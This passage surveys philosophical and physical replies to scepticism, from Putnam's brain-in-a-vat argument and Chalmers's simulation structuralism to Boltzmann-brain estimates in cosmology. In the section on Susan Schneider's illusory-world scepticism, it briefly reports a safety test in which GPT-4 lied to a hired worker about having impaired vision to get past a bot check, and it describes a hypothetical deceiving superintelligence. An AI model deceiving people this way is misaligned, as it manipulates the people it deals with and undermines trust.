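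Brueckner had seen the difficulty and answered it by considering both cases.

1. Either trees are program features or they are not.
2. If they are not, the simple argument shows that I am not envatted.
3. If they are, then an envatted brain that believes there are trees around it is right.
4. So either I am not envatted, or being envatted would leave some of my beliefs about the world true.

The sceptic needs two claims: that I do not know that I am not envatted, and that if I am envatted, everything I think I know about the external world is false. Brueckner thinks the sceptic's argument fails whether the second claim is true or false. His argument shows that if the second claim is true, I am not envatted. Rinner disagrees that this defeats the sceptic, because I might not be envatted and still not know it, in which case both of the sceptic's claims would be true.

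Rinner is right about the logic, and both of the sceptic's claims may be true, but nobody who has followed Brueckner's reasoning can know them both. If I knew that being envatted would make all those beliefs false, I could add Brueckner's argument and deduce that I am not envatted. By the closure principle I would then know that I am not envatted, which contradicts the sceptic's other claim, that I do not know this.

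### Learning about the world from an armchair

Michael McKinsey pointed out in 1991 that externalism seems to make some knowledge far too easy to get. The following version of the problem resembles Putnam's argument.

1. If nobody in my speech community had ever had contact with water, I would have no concept of water.
2. I have a concept of water.
3. So somebody in my speech community has had contact with water.

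Philosophical reflection supports premise 1, and I know premise 2 by noticing what I am thinking, so I seem to have learned a fact about history without investigating the past. If that is absurd, Putnam's argument may be absurd for the same reason.

One response is that premise 1 is false. Burge allows that people on a planet without water could acquire the concept of water by theorising about H₂O, provided they had met hydrogen and oxygen. Thorpe and Wright, in *Putnam's Proof Revisited* (2022), suggest instead that an argument can be valid and have justified premises without giving anyone a reason to believe its conclusion. They imagine a zoologist with malaria who seems to see a jaguar and thinks, "That cat is a magnificent specimen." The zoologist then wonders whether the animal is a hallucination, and reasons that a thought about *that cat* needs a cat to be about. This reasoning doesn't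 help, because a person who suspects a hallucination no longer has a reason to assume that the thought is about anything. McKinsey's argument has the same fault, because if I seriously suspect that all the water I have ever seen was a hallucination, I can no longer be sure that "water" expresses a concept.

Thorpe and Wright think that Putnam's argument probably escapes this fault, as long as an envatted brain can still think. If it can, externalism affects only which thoughts it has. Suspecting that I am envatted would give me no reason to doubt that my words mean something, and I could still say what they mean by disquotation. Thorpe and Wright compare their verdict on whether the argument begs the question to "not proven" in a Scottish court.

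But they also doubt whether a computer's impulses are the right kind of cause to give words a meaning, and they say that if a brain in a vat could think nothing definite, Putnam's argument would be no better than McKinsey's. The argument's value as evidence therefore depends on what is sufficient for reference, which Putnam's condition leaves open. It still has some force in a debate, because a sceptic who describes the scenario to me has to assume that I understand the description, and someone who accepts externalism can reply that if I understand it, I am not in that scenario.

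### A situation its victim could not describe

Thomas Nagel accepted the argument for the sake of discussion but denied that it helps against skepticism. If a brain in a vat can't think the truth about its situation, perhaps I can't think the truth about mine, because I lack the concepts and have no way of getting them. Nagel considered this worry a form of skepticism too.

The current Stanford entry replies that, given externalism, this worry has no content. Someone who learns Danish or Chinese may gain new concepts, but speakers of those languages live in the same space and time as the rest of us and deal with many of the same things. Concepts as foreign to us as ours are to an envatted brain would have to apply to objects that we could not describe in terms of anything in space and time, and we cannot make sense of that under the causal condition.

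Nagel doesn't need this much detail. Thorpe and Wright describe his predicament using little more than the ideas of a thinker, reference and importance. On their description, there are facts that would matter enormously to us if we knew them, but our situation prevents us from referring to the things they involve. It doesn't require contact with anything exotic, but it describes ignorance rather than error, because we could be ignorant of such facts and still be right about trees.

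A sceptic can describe a scenario of error without mentioning brains or computers, by suggesting that my beliefs about the world are all false even though my experiences fit them perfectly. Thorpe and Wright answer with a murder case in which all the evidence points to Jon. One junior detective says only that perhaps Jon didn't do it, while another points out that Jon has a violent identical twin who could have taken the knife. Thorpe and Wright say that only the suggestion about the twin should worry the senior detective, because the other offers no rival explanation of the evidence.

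That is good advice about what to investigate, but it doesn't settle how probable the suggestion is. If the twin did it alone, Jon didn't do it, so "Jon didn't do it" is at least as probable as "the twin did it alone". Similarly, the bare hypothesis that all my beliefs about the world are false is at least as probable as any particular deception that would make them false. The bare hypothesis may still be very improbable, but not because it fails to explain anything.

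### Recent vats, simulated people and Boltzmann brains

Even if Putnam's argument is sound, it does not show that brains in vats are impossible. Thorpe compares its conclusion to "I exist", which I can know without looking around even though it could have been false. There may be possible worlds in which I am a brain in a vat and cannot think that I am one. In this sense, facts about meaning rule out a lifelong vat in principle, but only for someone who can think about brains and vats.

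A person whose brain was put in a vat last night learned the words "brain" and "vat" in the ordinary way. Those words keep their old meanings, at least for a while, so the person can correctly think that they are a brain in a vat. Putnam's argument does not apply to this case. Several philosophers concluded that the argument is therefore of little use against scepticism, since the sceptic can switch to an example like this one.

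Thorpe (2018), in *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument*, replies that the new example leaves the victim with evidence against it. Background knowledge can make a deception improbable even if everything would look the same, as with the disguised mules at the zoo. If I had been put in a vat a year ago, I would still have my earlier beliefs, including the belief that nobody then had the technology to do it. If the sceptic supposes instead that I was put in the vat before I formed any such beliefs, I would not yet have learned the word "brain", and Putnam's argument would apply again.

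Thorpe also considers the reverse case, in which I was a vat brain until last year and have had a body since. I could then use this year's evidence, such as the absence of any old vat equipment. The sceptic can combine the two cases by giving me a body for only a moment between two periods in a vat. That removes the evidence available in each case, but it leaves me no time to learn what a brain is.

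Thorpe and Wright later described a case that is harder to dismiss. The victim went into the vat a few years ago, after a normal education, and the deceiver has since supplied all the evidence that seems to show the technology is impossible. They take no firm position on the case. Neither reply seems to rule it out, because a deceiver could change what someone believes about brain surgery without changing their vocabulary. Externalism doesn't exclude this, so the case against it has to be that it is improbable. The need to rewrite beliefs makes it less probable, since that takes more skill than only running a vat.

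**The simulated person.** The answer depends on where the person's words came from. Suppose a simulated population developed its own language and had no contact with whoever runs the program. Their word "tree" would not refer to the trees outside, and Putnam's argument would apply to "brain" and "vat". The argument is less convincing for "computer", because a computer is anything that carries out computations, and some things inside the simulation do. People who had used those things might be able to describe the outer machine as another of the same kind, which the causal condition allows. They could then correctly think that they were in a simulation.

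Suppose instead that the designers modelled the simulated trees on real ones and gave the inhabitants the designers' own language. Putnam excluded this possibility by imagining a universe with no scientist in it. The inhabitants' words might then refer to things outside the simulation, and if so the argument would fail. It would also fail for a person whose mind the designers had copied from a living brain, because that person would be in much the same position as someone recently put in a vat.

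**The Boltzmann brain.** A bare Boltzmann brain, like Davidson's swamp copy, has had no past contact that could give "tree" a reference. The machinery in Putnam's universe also arose by chance, but it runs for a lifetime, and the same program feature lies behind one tree experience after another. Brueckner's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case similar to the Boltzmann brain, a vat whose computer stimulates the brain at random. An externalist would say that this victim's sentences express no thoughts. If I were such a victim, there would be no sceptical argument for me to consider, so Brueckner suggests that the hypothesis may undermine itself.

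This result looks stronger than Putnam's, since any thought about trees would show that I am not a bare Boltzmann brain. But the argument is also weakest here, because if I seriously suspect that my words mean nothing, I can't cite their meaning as evidence that they mean something, any more than the feverish zoologist can cite the jaguar. A fluctuated observer in a room is slightly different, because it might think about *that desk* while the desk lasts, though not about brains or the early universe. Externalism also doesn't change how many fluctuated observers a physical theory predicts, whatever it implies about their thoughts.

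## Ask whether the victim's beliefs would be false

Even if Putnam's argument fails, and a lifelong victim can correctly think that it is in a simulation, the victim may still be mostly right about its surroundings. David Chalmers argued for this in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003) and developed the argument in his book *Reality+* (2022). In the film *The Matrix*, machines store people's bodies and connect their brains to a simulated city. The hero, Neo, believes that he has hair, although his stored body is bald. Chalmers holds that Neo's belief is true.

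### A hypothesis about what tables are made of

Chalmers considers someone whose mind has always received its inputs from a computer simulation of an entire world and sent its outputs back to it. Anyone who supposes this about themselves, he argues, is supposing three things:

1. Physics rests on computation. There is a level of bits below electrons and quarks, and something more basic may run the bits.
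2. Beings outside our space and time created the physical world.
3. Our minds lie outside the physical world and interact with it.

He adds that the creators designed the computation as a simulation of a world.

Tables would still exist if all three claims were true. Edward Fredkin proposed that the universe is fundamentally some sort of computer, and if he is right, tables consist of bits in much the way that they consist of molecules. Many religious people accept the second claim, and Descartes accepted something like the third, but no one concludes that they should therefore stop believing in tables. Chalmers points out that the simulation hypothesis describes the same situation as the three claims together. Both describe a mind, a computation that the mind interacts with, and someone who built the computation, so anyone who accepts one description should accept the other.

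The third claim fits a brain in a vat but not a simulated person, whose mind runs on the same computer as the surroundings. For simulated people, Chalmers therefore replaces it with the assumption that computation can produce a mind. Some theories of consciousness would not allow this. In *Two New Doubts about Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) argue that if consciousness is a basic feature of matter, as panpsychism holds, we could perhaps live in a simulation only as brains in vats.

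Chalmers rejects the objection that simulated physics is not physics. He argues that if physicists discovered a computation underneath electrons, they could keep believing in electrons without knowing what hardware ran it or why anyone built it. He does require the computation to cause our experiences in the right way, so a simulation with no such connection to anyone is only a simulation.

This reply assumes that the computation would underlie electrons, but a sceptic will say that it replaces them. To decide which is right, we need to know what makes something an electron.

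### Whatever plays the role

Chalmers's answer, set out in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, is structuralism about the physical world. On this view, claims about physical things are equivalent to claims about structure, meaning how things affect one another and our experience. Mass, for example, is whatever makes things hard to accelerate, subjects them to gravity and normally makes them feel heavy.

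A program might store the number 0.3 in its record of a cup. When a simulated hand pushes the cup with a force of 3 newtons, the program divides 3 by 0.3 and accelerates the cup at 10 metres per second squared. It uses the same number to work out the pull of gravity on the cup and how heavy the cup feels to someone who lifts it, so the stored number does everything that mass does.

Philosophers make this precise with a method named after Frank Ramsey. Write everything that physics and common sense say about mass as T(mass), then replace the word with a variable:

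∃φ T(φ)

This means that some property φ does everything that T attributes to mass. A structuralist holds that the two statements have the same content, so mass is whichever property makes the second one true. In 1928 Max Newman pointed out that if T describes only a mathematical pattern, any world with the right number of things will satisfy the formula. Chalmers therefore requires φ to be a reasonably natural property that stands in real causal relations. A running program can meet this condition, because changing the stored number would change how the cup moves.

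Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, puts the result in three lines:

1. Photons are whatever plays the photon role.
2. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play the photon role.
3. So if we are in a simulation, photons are digital entities.

By the same reasoning, a bit, or a pattern of bits, that plays the role of an electron is an electron.

Chalmers says that "mass" refers to whatever property plays the role of mass in the speaker's own world. His view therefore doesn't imply that a perfect simulation of the Empire State Building, running on a chip of a few grams, would weigh 331 million kilograms. If we are not in a simulation, the building in the computer has only virtual mass. If we have always been in a simulation, the mass of every building we have ever seen is computational, and the real Empire State Building still weighs 331 million kilograms.

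Structuralism also adds to Putnam's causal condition, which left open what is sufficient for reference. The loss of oxygen caused chemists to talk about phlogiston, but the word referred to nothing. For a structuralist, the cause must also fit the role we associate with the word.

In a simulated world, causal connections would run through a processor, the laws of nature would hold only as long as the operators allowed, and there would be a larger world outside. Chalmers tests whether each difference would make our beliefs false by imagining that we discovered it in an unsimulated universe. If we learned that a god sustains the laws of nature, or that mass derives from something deeper, we would not conclude that nothing has mass. This seems a fair test of what the word "mass" requires. Some theoretical beliefs could still be false, such as the belief that mass is fundamental.

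### There is a cup on the desk

Suppose someone sees a cup and believes that there is a cup on the desk. They also remember buying it last year.

| Situation | "There is a cup on the desk" | "I bought it last year" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal life | True | True |
| Lifelong simulation of a whole world | True, and the cup consists of bits | True, and so did the shop |
| Simulation that the person entered yesterday | False | False of this cup, though the person may have bought one like it |
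| Simulation that began this morning, along with the person | True | False, or true only of a model behind the memory |
| Bare Boltzmann brain | False, if it is a belief at all | False, if it is a belief at all |

In the lifelong simulation, something holds the coffee, stays put when nobody looks at it and would have fallen if the person had knocked it. The person's brain may be in a dark laboratory with no cup in it, but Chalmers says that this matters no more than our minds having no location would matter if Descartes were right. What matters is the thing the mind perceives and acts on.

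Someone who entered the simulation yesterday has spent their life among unsimulated cups and desks, so their words and their idea of space still refer to the outside world. Chalmers gives the example of a man who seems to be in a Las Vegas casino but is really in a laboratory in Tucson. He is wrong about being in a casino, though he is still right that he was born in Sydney.

The verdict on the recent arrival's cup can be challenged. Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, points out that a structuralist may apply a word like "cup" to anything that functions as a cup, whatever it is made of. The digital object might then be a cup even for the recent arrival. But the recent arrival also believes that the cup is on a desk in front of their body, in the space where that body has always been, and no cup is there.

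If the simulation and the person both began this morning, the results are reversed. The cup is there, but the person never bought it. In 2003 Chalmers counted such a person's beliefs about the past as false. He later suggested that whoever invented the memories would have needed a detailed model, which might make many of them true.

A bare Boltzmann brain has nothing around it that plays the role of a cup. Chalmers treats experiences that are orderly only by coincidence as a real sceptical scenario, because the successive glimpses of a cup have no common source. An observer that fluctuated into existence together with a room and a cup is in a better position, since something cup-shaped is on the desk for as long as the room lasts.

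### Whether space is more than a role

Many people will feel this misses the point, because they believe the cup is out there, at a certain distance and with a certain shape, and a pattern of voltages in a chip has neither that distance nor that shape. Terence Horgan defends this intuition. He thinks we are directly acquainted with spatial properties and that a brain in a vat attributes them to things that don't have them.

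Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, agrees that experience presents a primitive kind of space, which he calls Edenic. It is fundamental, Euclidean and the same for every observer. Nothing in a simulation exists in such a space, but physics suggests that nothing in our world does either. Relativity makes lengths depend on the observer's motion, and some theories of quantum gravity derive space from something that isn't spatial. Even so, the basketball player Michael Jordan is over six feet tall. If "six feet tall" required Edenic space, that belief would be false even in normal life.

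A sceptic can refuse to accept relativity, but the reply depends only on the conditional claim that if relativity is true, people still have heights. Most of us seem to accept that claim.

Christopher Peacocke's counterexample is a world with two dimensions of space where sounds interact only when they are close in pitch. Pitch then does part of what a third dimension would do, but it is not a direction in space. Chalmers asks us to suppose that this is our own world and that differences in pitch have always caused our experiences of depth. He thinks we would then say that pitch had turned out to be part of what space is. He admits that the case is less clear if pitch plays no part in spatial perception, so the role that makes something spatial has to include its effect on experience.

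In *Space, Structuralism, and Skepticism* (2019), Jonathan Vogel objects that spatial distance obeys necessary truths that need not hold of another relation that plays the same causal role. For example, it seems that the direct distance between two points can never exceed the distance by way of a third. The numbers in a computer obey this rule only because someone wrote the program that way. But in a complete simulation they do obey it, and the claim "there is a cup on the desk" is not about what must be true. The objection therefore threatens beliefs about the nature of space more than beliefs about cups. Anyone who shares Horgan's view that ordinary beliefs are about primitive space will reject this conclusion and still count a lifelong simulation as a deceiving scenario.

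### Companions without minds

Structuralism is much less help in showing that other people have minds. A digital object may be a train if it carries passengers along a track, but a digital person could talk and weep without feeling anything. Helton argues that even philosophers who define mental states by their causal roles should not expect structuralism to establish that other people have minds, because part of a mental state's role is its effect on other mental states, which outsiders can't observe. Beliefs about politics, religion, art and history would be threatened too, since these depend on what other people think. For example, I could be right that there is a cup on the desk but wrong that a friend chose it to please me.

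Chalmers accepts most of this. He is a structuralist about the physical world but not about consciousness, and he grants that simulators might leave out other minds to save effort or prevent suffering. Daniel Stoljar argues in *Chalmers v Chalmers* that this combination of views is inconsistent, which Chalmers denies in *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*. The dispute has limited importance here because someone can use structuralism against the sceptic without sharing Chalmers's views about consciousness.

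His reply to Helton in *The Simulation Hypothesis* relies on counting conscious inhabitants. Suppose a million simulations have one conscious inhabitant each, and one simulation has a billion. Almost all the simulations then have only one conscious inhabitant, but only about one conscious being in a thousand lives in them. This makes it less probable that a given inhabitant is the only conscious one in their simulation, but the result depends on the figures and doesn't show that one's own friends are conscious.

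### Simulations with parts missing

The argument works best when the computer simulates everything. If it simulates only one room, the simulation lacks the structure that would make beliefs about Paris true. A simulation that leaves out microscopic detail could contain cups but no electrons. Chalmers compares such cases to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who grows up on an enormous stage set. Truman is right about the tables in front of him but wrong about nearly everything beyond the set. Chalmers thinks it would be worse to learn that one was in Truman's position than to learn that one had always lived in the Matrix.

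Eric Schwitzgebel has proposed a simulation of a single city, whose residents vanish when they cross the boundary and later return with false memories of a trip. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, asks where the memories would come from. If he remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California, something must have produced Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation, and Chalmers would have noticed if it were a crude model. The same applies to everyone that anyone in the city has spoken to. He concludes that a small simulation tends to grow into a large one, unless it is tiny, such as one person alone in a room for a few minutes with few memories in mind.

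The simulators could escape this by altering people's memories and judgements directly, or by making someone live out a script. A scripted experience of a cup doesn't require a working model of a cup. Chalmers classes these cases as mind control and sets them aside as a separate problem. That is reasonable as a defence of simulated worlds, but it doesn't help a victim who wants to know whether there is a cup. Even without mind control, he would give at least a one in ten chance that, if we are in a simulation, it is a small one.

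### Illusory world scepticism

In *Illusory world skepticism*, Susan Schneider grants that simulated worlds are real but still defends a form of scepticism. She imagines Pandora, a superintelligent AI that builds a simulation to deceive its inhabitants. Pandora gives it a fake history, an invented religion and laws unlike those of her own world, and fills the simulation's internet with AI systems that spread disinformation. The objects there are real digital objects, but Schneider calls the world illusory because Pandora set out to mislead people on a large scale.

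She also argues that we should take such a case seriously if we accept that we are probably in a simulation. Technological civilisations elsewhere could be billions of years old, and the most advanced would probably consist of superintelligent AI, so the simulation's most likely creator is an AI. AI systems can deceive people. In a safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots and told the worker it was a person with impaired vision. Schneider concludes that there is a real chance, though perhaps less than ten percent, that our world is illusory.

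But if someone like Pandora invented our laws and our history, we can learn little from our astronomy about who lives outside. This argument therefore gives less support to scenarios in which the deception is more thorough.

Chalmers replies that an architect who intends to deceive people may fail. If Pandora thinks she has tricked people into believing in tables, she has made a philosophical mistake, because the tables exist. Her invented laws don't deceive anyone either, because the inhabitants' beliefs about gravity are about gravity in their own world. At most, the inhabitants don't know the laws outside it.

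This answers the claim that everything in Pandora's world is an illusion, though Schneider may not have meant that. But if Pandora started the simulation last century and planted records of ancient Rome, beliefs about Rome may well be false. Lies from her AI systems would also cause false beliefs, as they would in any world. Chalmers accepts that there could be many such illusions and that they support scepticism about particular beliefs.

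### What this does to the sceptic's argument

According to the closure argument, if I know that I have hands, I can know that I am not a handless brain in a vat. Chalmers objects to the word "handless". If the sceptic says only that I have always been a brain whose inputs come from a simulated world, it doesn't follow that I lack hands, so I may know that I have hands without knowing whether I am in a vat. If the sceptic adds that I have no hands, the scenario is no longer the lifelong simulation that made the sceptic's worry vivid.

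None of this makes a lifelong simulation less probable. Chalmers holds that we can't know we aren't in one. He claims only that most of our ordinary beliefs would be true there. He is inclined to think those true beliefs would count as knowledge, but he leaves the question open.

If a complete simulation is itself a real physical world, one familiar reply to scepticism is easier to defend. Some philosophers say that we should believe in a real physical world because it best explains our experience. Sceptics answer that a computer simulation explains it just as well, but we would no longer have to show that the simulation is the worse explanation. The remaining cases tend to be more complicated. If someone was captured recently, for instance, their experiences before and after the capture need different explanations.

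Chalmers would dismiss the hypothesis that experience is purely random because it leaves the order in our lives unexplained. This objection is harder to make against Boltzmann brains, because some physical theories predict them. He rejects the inference that we are such brains, but structuralism doesn't help him do so, because even under structuralism there is no cup when a bare brain seems to see one.

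## Count the observers that chance would produce

Unlike vats and simulations, Boltzmann brains don't have to be built by anyone. If matter moves at random for long enough, it will sometimes form a brain by accident, and physicists can estimate how often. The estimate depends on how much order a brain needs, how long the universe lasts, and whether anything still moves at random after the stars have burned out. A rough figure for the order is good enough, but physicists disagree about the other two.

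### The cost of a fluctuation

The molecules of a gas can have many different positions and speeds without any change in the gas's temperature or pressure. Each exact arrangement is a microstate, and the microstates that look alike from outside make up a macrostate. Boltzmann defined the entropy S of a macrostate as the logarithm of the number W of microstates in it:

S = k log W

The constant k only sets the units, and without it W = e^S. Equilibrium is the macrostate with by far the most microstates, so a gas ends up there and nearly always stays.

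Suppose that over a very long time the gas spends about as long in each microstate as in any other. The fraction of time it spends in a more orderly macrostate F is then that macrostate's share of the microstates:

P(F) ≈ W_F / W_eq = e^(S_F) / e^(S_eq) = e^(−ΔS)

Here ΔS is the drop in entropy from equilibrium. In a box of gas, requiring one particular molecule to be in the left half halves the number of arrangements, so it lowers the entropy by ln 2, or about 0.69. Ten chosen molecules will all be on the left about one time in a thousand, and a hundred about one time in 10³⁰. The ten-molecule dip in entropy is a tenth as deep as the hundred-molecule dip and about 10²⁷ times as common.

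Anything that forms by chance will therefore usually have very little order around it. Carroll (2013), in *The Higgs Boson vs. Boltzmann Brains*, compares this to monkeys typing at random. A monkey that has just typed the first act of *Hamlet* will almost certainly type nonsense next. Similarly, the surroundings of a brain that forms by chance will almost always be near equilibrium.

Carroll argues that a system in equilibrium is more likely to produce a brain directly by chance than through evolution. Evolution works on Earth because the Earth is far from equilibrium, which it owes to the extremely orderly early universe. Chance would first have to produce that early universe, or at least a biosphere, and either requires a far larger drop in entropy than a single brain does. A brain in empty space would freeze and then slowly fall apart. Since most fluctuations look statistically the same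 forwards and backwards in time, a typical Boltzmann brain would slowly come together and then warm up.

### From Boltzmann's galaxy to a lone brain

In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that a mechanical system with a limited range of possible states eventually returns as close as one likes to its starting state. Ernst Zermelo used this result to argue, against Boltzmann, that entropy cannot always increase.

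One answer Boltzmann suggested, in 1896, was that the universe, or our part of it, began in a very improbable state, which is close to the modern view. Another, which he credited to his assistant Schuetz, was that our world is a rare fluctuation about the size of our galaxy. Living things could exist only in such a region, so we shouldn't be surprised to find ourselves in one. Its inhabitants would call whichever direction of time led to lower entropy the past.

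In 1931 Arthur Eddington found a flaw in the idea that our world is a chance fluctuation. If we require only that a fluctuation contain mathematical physicists, we should expect it to be as disordered as their existence allows, and they do not need a whole galaxy. Richard Feynman later used this argument in his undergraduate lectures to predict that, if our world were a fluctuation, any part we looked at for the first time should be disordered. Astronomers keep finding other orderly stars and galaxies, so Feynman concluded that the order dates from the beginning of the universe.

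The idea of a lone brain came later and took Eddington's argument to its limit. Albrecht and Sorbo wrote of "Boltzmann's brain paradox" in their 2004 paper *Can the universe afford inflation?*

### Two universes

Carroll estimates the number of brains for space at a temperature of about 10⁻³³ electronvolts, which is what empty space should have in the distant future if its energy stays constant. A thin gas of particles fills the space, mostly photons and gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Each has an energy of about T and contributes about one unit of entropy. Making a brain of mass M uses up M/T of these particles, so

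ΔS ≈ M / T

Carroll supposes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons. These weigh about a gram and have an energy of about 6 × 10³² electronvolts, so ΔS is about 10⁶⁶ and brains form at a rate of about e^(−10⁶⁶). Measuring the rate per billion years instead of per second would barely change the exponent.

Universe A is as big as the observable part of our universe and lasts 10¹⁸ seconds, roughly the age of ours. Its volume and lifetime multiply the rate by about 10⁹⁶. But e^(10⁶⁶) has more than 10⁶⁵ digits, so the expected number of Boltzmann brains is still practically zero.

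Universe B is the same size but lasts e^(10¹²²) seconds, which is roughly how long a system with the entropy of our own distant future would take to return to an earlier state. The number of brains is then

e^(−10⁶⁶) × e^(10¹²²) = e^(10¹²² − 10⁶⁶) ≈ e^(10¹²²)

The rarity of brains makes almost no difference here, since subtracting 10⁶⁶ from 10¹²² changes it by one part in 10⁵⁶.

Both universes contain the same number of ordinary observers, because all of them live after the orderly beginning. Carroll puts the number between 10¹¹, roughly the number of people who have ever lived on Earth, and 10¹²⁴. The upper figure allows 10¹⁰⁰ observers for each of 10²⁴ stars, in case advanced civilisations run vast numbers of simulated people. Even at that figure, Boltzmann brains overwhelmingly outnumber ordinary observers in universe B.

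These numbers are so lopsided that the definition of a brain hardly matters. The same formula gives rough figures for larger things:

| What forms by chance | Mass | Drop in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A minimal brain | 1 gram | 6 × 10⁶⁵ |
| A human brain | 1.4 kilograms | 8 × 10⁶⁸ |
| A person in a furnished room | 1 tonne | 6 × 10⁷¹ |
| The Earth | 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms | 3 × 10⁹³ |

Minimal brains are far more common than rooms, which are far more common than planets. But every figure in the last column is tiny compared with 10¹²², so in universe B even the planets that form by chance vastly outnumber the ordinary observers. These numbers do not by themselves determine what credence is justified.

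### Empty space as a box of gas

An eternal classical gas with a limited range of states is like universe B, and nearly all of its observers are Boltzmann brains. Cosmologists did not worry about this for most of the twentieth century, because they thought the universe would either collapse long before such a brain could form or expand until no matter was left to make one.

In 1998 astronomers found strong evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation, which is part of the standard model of cosmology, is that empty space has a constant energy, called the cosmological constant, that does not thin out as space expands. If this energy is constant, the universe will approach a condition called de Sitter space, in which each observer has a horizon roughly ten billion light years away and no signal from beyond it can ever arrive. In the 1970s Gary Gibbons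 and Stephen Hawking showed that this horizon gives the space inside it a temperature, much as Hawking had shown for black holes.

The result looks like a box of gas that stays slightly warm forever. In *Can the Higgs Boson Save Us From the Menace of the Boltzmann Brains?*, Boddy and Carroll (2013) point out that this picture uses only familiar physics, not speculation about other universes. If this picture is right, our universe is like universe B.

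### Whether anything happens in a stationary state

The comparison with a gas may be wrong, however. The molecules of a gas keep moving even if its temperature never changes. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, argue that nothing corresponds to this motion in the vacuum state of de Sitter space, which is stationary. The simplest stationary state is one with a definite energy E. In suitable units, it changes with time only by an overall factor that has no observable effect:

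ψ(t) = e^(−iEt) ψ(0)

They blame the confusion on the phrase "quantum fluctuation", which physicists use for three different things:

- A vacuum fluctuation is a spread in the results that a measurement could give. An electron in an atom has no exact position, but this does not mean that it is jumping about.
- A measurement-induced fluctuation is the variation in results when someone measures the same thing repeatedly. This requires a measuring device that starts in an orderly state.
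- A Boltzmann fluctuation is a change over time in which entropy actually falls.

A Boltzmann brain can form only through a Boltzmann fluctuation. A particle detector in de Sitter space would register warmth, but the vacuum contains no detectors, and Boddy and colleagues conclude that nothing there fluctuates.

On this view, our universe is still approaching the vacuum state. According to cosmic no-hair theorems, matter and radiation disappear across the horizon and each region settles towards the vacuum exponentially fast. Only a finite and presumably small number of brains would form during this process, so ordinary observers would still outnumber them.

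The argument assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the wave function never collapses. If the wave function sometimes collapses at random, as in the theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber, Boddy and colleagues expect that a thermal state would really fluctuate. Tumulka (2018), in *The Problem of Boltzmann Brains and How Bohmian Mechanics Helps Solve It*, reports that David Wallace, a leading advocate of many worlds, disagrees with the argument's claim that nothing moves in a stationary state.

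Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel have pointed out another difficulty. The quantum description of one region can stay constant even if it combines many branches in which things happen, just as the average position of many pendulums can stay constant while they all swing. Boddy and colleagues answer that they know the full state of the vacuum, including what lies beyond the horizon, so they don't need to rely on a description of one region. Carroll thinks the universe is unlikely to end up in the kind of state Bennett and Riedel describe, but says the possibility deserves more study.

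In Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory, particles always have definite positions, and their velocities depend on how the phase of the wave function varies from place to place. Tumulka shows that in the simplest kind of stationary state the phase is the same everywhere, so every particle stands still. Such a state could contain matter in the shape of a brain, but the brain could not think.

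The distant future of the universe is more complicated because space keeps expanding. Tumulka models it with a single quantum field that has a definite value everywhere. For a wave in this field with wavenumber k, where H is the rate at which space expands, the strength of the wave at time t is

φ_k(t) = c_k √(1 + k² e^(−2Ht) / H²)

The second term under the root shrinks to zero, which leaves the constant c_k. Shorter waves take longer to freeze, but Tumulka argues that even before they do, their motion is too simple to support a mind. The same behaviour holds for a large class of wave functions, so Boltzmann brains do not occur in this model. Goldstein, Struyve and Tumulka (2015), in *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations*, say that it is clear in any given Bohmian model whether Boltzmann brains occur. But a single field of this kind is much simpler than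 the matter in a brain, so this model's result may not hold in a realistic theory.

**Decoherent histories.** This approach assigns probabilities to whole sequences of events, as long as the alternative sequences do not interfere with one another. Seth Lloyd applied it to cosmology in *Decoherent histories approach to the cosmological measure problem* (2016). As Carroll summarises the argument, it is easy to construct sets of such sequences in which all sorts of things happen, even if the overall state is stationary. If an event counts as happening whenever it belongs to one of these sets, Boltzmann brains are almost unavoidable, even in empty space with no vacuum energy and a temperature of zero. Under this standard, Boltzmann brains can hardly be used to choose between cosmological theories, because nearly all the theories would have the same problem.

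### If nothing can leave

Boddy and colleagues' argument requires disturbances to leave a region for good, so there must be somewhere for them to go. In 2002 Dyson, Kleban and Susskind argued in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* that there may be no such place. They treated the region inside the horizon as a complete, closed system and calculated its maximum entropy from the horizon's area. Carroll puts this entropy at about 10¹²², which gives the system roughly e^(10¹²²) independent quantum states. Because that number is finite, a quantum version of Poincaré's theorem applies, and the system eventually returns arbitrarily close to any earlier state. Boddy and colleagues agree that Boltzmann brains would then return too.

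Dyson and colleagues considered whole universes more than lone brains. They estimated that e^(10¹⁰⁰) microstates look just like our universe today. Only about e^(10¹⁰) of these could have developed from inflation, the brief burst of rapid expansion with which most cosmologists think the universe began. If universes arise by recurrence, almost every one like ours must have come about through a long series of coincidences. Stranger universes would be even more common. In one of these, the microwave background might be 10 degrees above absolute zero instead of 2.7, with all the chemical elements in their present proportions. In a normal history, that much heat would have destroyed fragile atomic nuclei early on, but such universes would outnumber those like ours because a hotter universe has more microstates. Dyson and colleagues suggested that perhaps the only reasonable conclusion is that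 we don't live in a world with a true cosmological constant.

Albrecht and Sorbo accept much of this framework but dispute how improbable it is for inflation to start. They hold that the probability depends on the drop in entropy of the whole system, including the part that the fluctuation leaves alone. In a box of radiation at room temperature, for example, squeezing the radiation from one cubic centimetre into a cubic millimetre is about e^(5 × 10⁸) times as probable as squeezing the radiation from two cubic centimetres into the same space, because it disturbs less of the box. Inflation could likewise start in a tiny patch while everything else stayed in equilibrium, and then produce a vast universe full of ordinary observers. On their calculation, inflation is far more probable than other ways of producing our universe, and the Boltzmann brain paradox disappears. Dyson and colleagues reach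 the opposite result because they hold that nothing outside the horizon counts, and the horizon during inflation is very small. Albrecht and Sorbo acknowledge that this view also has a strong theoretical basis.

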